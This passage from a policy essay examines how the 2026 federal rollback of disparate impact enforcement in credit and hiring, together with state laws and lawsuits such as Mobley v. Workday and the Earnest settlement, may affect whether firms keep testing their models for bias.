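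Two nonprofits and two companies that test lenders' models, BLDS and SolasAI, sued to overturn the rule in May 2026. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), they argue that the credit statute forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits, a phrase the Supreme Court used in *Griggs* when describing disparate impact. They add that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the statute to intentional discrimination. The second argument is weaker, because Congress rejects bills for many reasons. The bureau thinks the statute's text is decisive, with no need to consider its purpose.

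The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case continues. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, reports that the two sides will file briefs until January 12, 2027. It expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the bureau may well win there. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of community development groups brought a second lawsuit in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026.

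A federal appeals court has also had an opportunity to decide whether the credit statute authorizes disparate impact claims. In a case about a credit union, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked the court to hold that it does not. The court upheld a judgment for the defendants in August 2026. The Chamber's summary of the case, *Sixela Investment Group v. Hope Federal Credit Union* (2026), mentions no ruling on the disparate impact question.

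### The Federal Trade Commission's withdrawal

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) shares responsibility for the credit statute and has used it mainly against car dealers. In August 2026, its two members voted to stop bringing all disparate impact claims. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* also abandons a newer theory that discrimination in almost any industry could count as an unfair business practice. The agency will still bring cases of intentional discrimination in lending. The statement does not bind the public or override state law.

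The commission also released firms from duties they had already accepted. It changed three earlier settlements involving car dealers, and American Banker reports that the commission will no longer monitor or enforce them. The dealers can't recover the penalties they paid. A firm that negotiates a settlement may expect its long-term obligations, such as testing, to last only as long as the commission wants to enforce them.

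The policy statement criticizes the measurements as well as the doctrine. It calls BISG, the usual method of estimating race from names and addresses, "sordid", and it includes the four-fifths rule and Fisher's exact test in a list of other suspect methods. The complaint about BISG has some merit, though the method's errors can hide a disparity as well as create one. The objection to Fisher's test is harder to understand, since an employer can use the test in its defense to show that chance could easily explain a gap.

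### The employment commission's plans

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, but had not done so as of August 2026. Ogletree Deakins (2026), a law firm, lists the rescission among ten actions on the commission's agenda and stresses that the agenda is a statement of intent and doesn't change the law. *The Big Ten*, a guide from the law firm Constangy, says the commission plans a final rule to rescind the guidelines and a separate proposal to end their recordkeeping requirements. The commission has completed at least one of the ten actions. On July 6 it rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action.

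Without the Uniform Guidelines, Title VII would still prohibit disparate impact, and employers would still have to show that a challenged test is related to the job. But employers would lose the agencies' official description of what counts as good evidence. An employer with a selection-rate ratio of 0.85 could no longer cite the guidelines to argue that its result needs no explanation, though a court might still find the four-fifths rule useful.

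The plans for data may matter more to people who test models. Large employers must report the race and sex of their workforce each year on the EEO-1 form. The commission voted 2–1 to propose ending these reports and published the proposal on July 23 (Federal Register, 2026). Seyfarth, a law firm, calls the reports the federal government's most comprehensive source of demographic information about US workforces. The requirement stands until the commission issues a final rule. If employers also no longer had to record the race and sex of the people they select, some would probably stop collecting the data needed to calculate an adverse impact ratio.

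After all these changes, whether someone can challenge a model's disparate impact depends on the kind of decision and on who brings the case:

| Decision | Federal agencies | Private lawsuit under federal law | Lawsuit under state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage | Largely stopped enforcing | Yes, under the Fair Housing Act | In some states |
| Car loan or credit card | Largely stopped enforcing | Only if a court rejects the CFPB's reading | In some states |
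| Hiring | Largely stopped enforcing | Yes, under Title VII | In some states |

If legal duty drives testing, a lender should cut testing first for car loans and credit cards, and keep more of it for mortgages. Comparing these products within one lender would be more informative than looking at the overall trend, because the lender's managers, staff and reputation would be the same across products.

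### The duty Colorado repealed

Colorado withdrew a duty written specifically for AI. Its 2024 act required firms that build or use high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. A firm using such a system would have had to run a risk management program, assess the system every year, and tell the state attorney general about any discrimination it discovered.

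Colorado's legislature postponed the act until June 30, 2026, then repealed the duty and replaced the act in May 2026, weeks before firms would have had to comply. Colorado's experience is therefore not evidence of what firms do when they lose a duty already in force, but it may still affect how they respond to future laws. A company that hired staff and tested its systems early paid for work that the state ended up not requiring, an expense it could have avoided by waiting. Firms facing the EU's AI Act, which has also been postponed, could reasonably conclude that waiting saves money. Existing laws against discrimination still apply to models in Colorado, so early testing may have been useful anyway.

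### Programs that banks ended early

The clearest evidence of a change in behavior concerns special purpose credit programs, which are loan programs that use eligibility rules written by people rather than machine learning. In 1976 Congress allowed lenders to create them for groups with special social needs, and some were open only to borrowers of a particular race or sex. For example, a bank might offer easier terms to Black people buying their first home.

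Federal agencies used to encourage these programs. The CFPB's new credit rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for them. In June 2026, the bureau withdrew its 2020 advice on designing a program, calling it "now outdated" (Law360, *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*). In August, seven agencies rescinded 2022 guidance that had encouraged the programs (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*).

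Place (2026), in *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban*, reports that some banks had already ended their programs by then because they saw the government's action coming. The new credit rule took effect a month before the August guidance, so some of these banks may have just been complying with the rule. But at least one lender seems to have reacted earlier. When Rise Economy, a California nonprofit and one of the plaintiffs in the May lawsuit, encouraged the lender to start a program for small businesses, the lender cited the proposed rule and suggested that Rise Economy take its concerns to the CFPB.

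This suggests that lenders respond to the law they expect as well as the law in force, as technology companies did when they prepared for regulation. A program open only to Black borrowers uses race explicitly, so keeping it exposes a bank to claims of disparate treatment. Testing a model for disparities carries much less of that risk, so lenders may not drop it as quickly.

### Whether firms have cut model testing

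The most direct evidence on testing comes from the two companies in the May lawsuit. BLDS analyzes lenders' models and policies and helps lenders prepare for fair lending exams. SolasAI licenses software that finds the inputs behind a disparity and suggests alternative models. Both say clients have cut spending on their services because of the new credit rule. SolasAI also says that other firms paused negotiations on new contracts, and that it had to delay raising money because demand for its disparate impact product had weakened.

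These statements are allegations by companies that must show the rule harms them in order to sue, and they give no figures and name no clients. A lender could also spend less on consultants because it has moved the work to its own staff. Still, the account is specific, and it describes the reaction one would expect if lenders had been buying these services to reduce legal risk. The companies sued almost two months before the rule took effect, so any clients who had cut spending because of it did so in anticipation.

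SolasAI had also expected lenders to use its tools on more marketing models, which choose who sees an offer of credit. Regulation B used to cover acts that discouraged people from applying, but the new version covers only statements, so a lender has less reason under federal credit law to check whether its model shows offers mainly to White customers. Testing may fall most for these models, because few lenders seem to have tested them routinely.

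Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026), a legal commentary, recommends that lenders refocus their programs under the credit statute on disparate treatment and proxies. It also warns them not to abandon disparate impact analysis, because they can still be liable under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. A lender that follows this advice might keep its fair lending department but search less hard for alternative models. Outsiders would have difficulty noticing the change because lenders don't publish their searches.

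There is no comparable evidence for companies that sell hiring tools. Examiners never supervised them, so the federal retreat removes less oversight from them than from lenders.

Even a well-documented fall in testing would be hard to interpret, because agencies have added a legal threat while removing a duty. The National Fair Housing Alliance alleges in its complaint that the CFPB treats efforts to reduce disparate impact as encouraging disparate treatment, and that this signals to lenders that the plaintiffs' analyses are illegal. The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion suggests a similar threat. A lender that stops searching for fairer models might do so because the search is no longer required, or because it fears being accused of discrimination if it acts on the results. Both explanations would support the view that law influences firms more than their own convictions do, but only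 the first would show what firms do when a duty ends and no new threat replaces it.

### State duties and the Earnest settlement

States have kept or added duties as federal agencies withdrew. American Banker reports that California, Illinois, New Jersey and New York have expressly put disparate impact into state law. NCLC adds that Maryland did so for housing in May 2026, and that New York's financial regulator reminded lenders in writing that the state's fair lending law still covers disparate impact.

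Some of these rules deal directly with automated decisions. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, apply disparate impact to automated hiring tools and require employers to keep related records for four years. A court or agency considering a claim may look at whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the test was, and what the employer did about the results. This partly corrects the incentive Title VII gives employers to avoid testing, because not testing can now count against them. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups. New Jersey's rules of December 2025 explain how disparate impact applies to employment, housing and credit, including automated decisions.

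Massachusetts has also used existing law against a lender's model. In July 2025, less than three months after the president's order, its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a company that makes and refinances student loans. She alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact. One input was the average default rate at an applicant's college, which she said put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. That allegation resembles the earlier complaint about Upstart's use of education data. She also alleged that Earnest had automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status.

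Earnest agreed to set up written policies, testing and oversight for its models, and to report to the attorney general. The resulting program is much like what federal examiners used to expect. But a state can pursue only a few such cases, usually after something has gone wrong, whereas examiners came back regularly.

The federal government may also try to block state disparate impact laws. According to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*, the president's order told the Attorney General to determine whether federal authority overrides them. Until a court rules that it does, firms have to comply with those laws.

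### Mobley v. Workday

Private lawsuits don't depend on an agency's priorities. Derek Mobley sued Workday, a hiring software company, in 2023, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission filed a brief in 2024 supporting his argument that the law could cover such a company. The commission now opposes disparate impact liability, but Mobley can continue his case without its support.

In May 2025, a federal judge in California let the age discrimination claim go forward as a nationwide collective action, in which people with similar claims can join one lawsuit. It covers applicants aged 40 or over whom Workday's tools may have kept from advancing since September 2020. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. The judge decided that the applicants had enough in common to pursue the question together, but she has not found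 that the tools discriminate.

The lawsuit gives vendors a reason to test for age bias, which lenders mostly ignore. The Justice Department's constitutional argument is also weaker against this case than against a race claim, because the Constitution lets governments classify people by age much more freely than by race.

However, age claims put less pressure on vendors to look for models with smaller disparities. Under the federal age discrimination statute, an employer can defend a practice by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The Supreme Court has held that this defense does not require the employer to consider whether another practice would do less harm. A vendor worried only about age claims would want to know its model's disparities and have a good explanation for them, but it would have less reason to train many alternatives.

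### Why liability can outlast an administration

A lender that stops testing its models for disparate impact has to consider future regulators as well as current ones. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally gives applicants five years to sue, so someone a model rejected in August 2026 could sue until August 2031, more than two years after the next president takes office. If a court or a new administration restored disparate-impact liability by then, the lender would need to explain a model it had never tested, possibly after the people who built it had left.

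The credit statute gives lenders some protection against this by excusing acts done in good faith to conform to an official CFPB rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender sued in 2030 would certainly cite the 2026 rule. A plaintiff could reply that the rule allowed lenders to ignore disparities but did not require them to, so using the model was not an act done to conform to the rule. It is unclear who would win. The defense does not apply to claims under the Fair Housing Act or state law, so it is least useful to mortgage lenders and to companies that lend in states like California.

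Suppose a lender spends $300,000 a year on testing, which prevents the violations it would otherwise commit. With examiners checking, it estimates that without testing it would face a 20% chance each year of a case costing $5 million, an expected loss of $1 million. If the examiners stop, it estimates an 8% chance of a private or state case, and the expected loss falls to $400,000, which is still more than testing costs. For a smaller lender with the same testing bill, a case might cost only $2 million. Its expected loss would fall from $400,000 to $160,000, so it would now save money by stopping the tests. Weaker enforcement may therefore end testing at smaller lenders while large ones continue.

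A firm's response also depends on where it operates. A lender that uses one model nationwide may test it everywhere because a few states hold it responsible for disparities. It could also build a separate model for those states or withdraw a product there, as one employer did with automated hiring tools in New York. If the lender wants to keep a single model, testing it everywhere is cheaper, which gives strict states some influence over how the lender treats applicants elsewhere.

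The Supreme Court could still remove much of this liability, and how much would depend on its reasoning. If it held only that the credit statute does not cover disparate impact, state laws and the Fair Housing Act would be unaffected. If it held that the Constitution forbids liability for racial disparities without proof of intent, state laws would be vulnerable as well, because equal protection also binds the states. Lenders in every state would then have much less reason to test for racial disparities, though the ruling might leave claims about age or disability intact.
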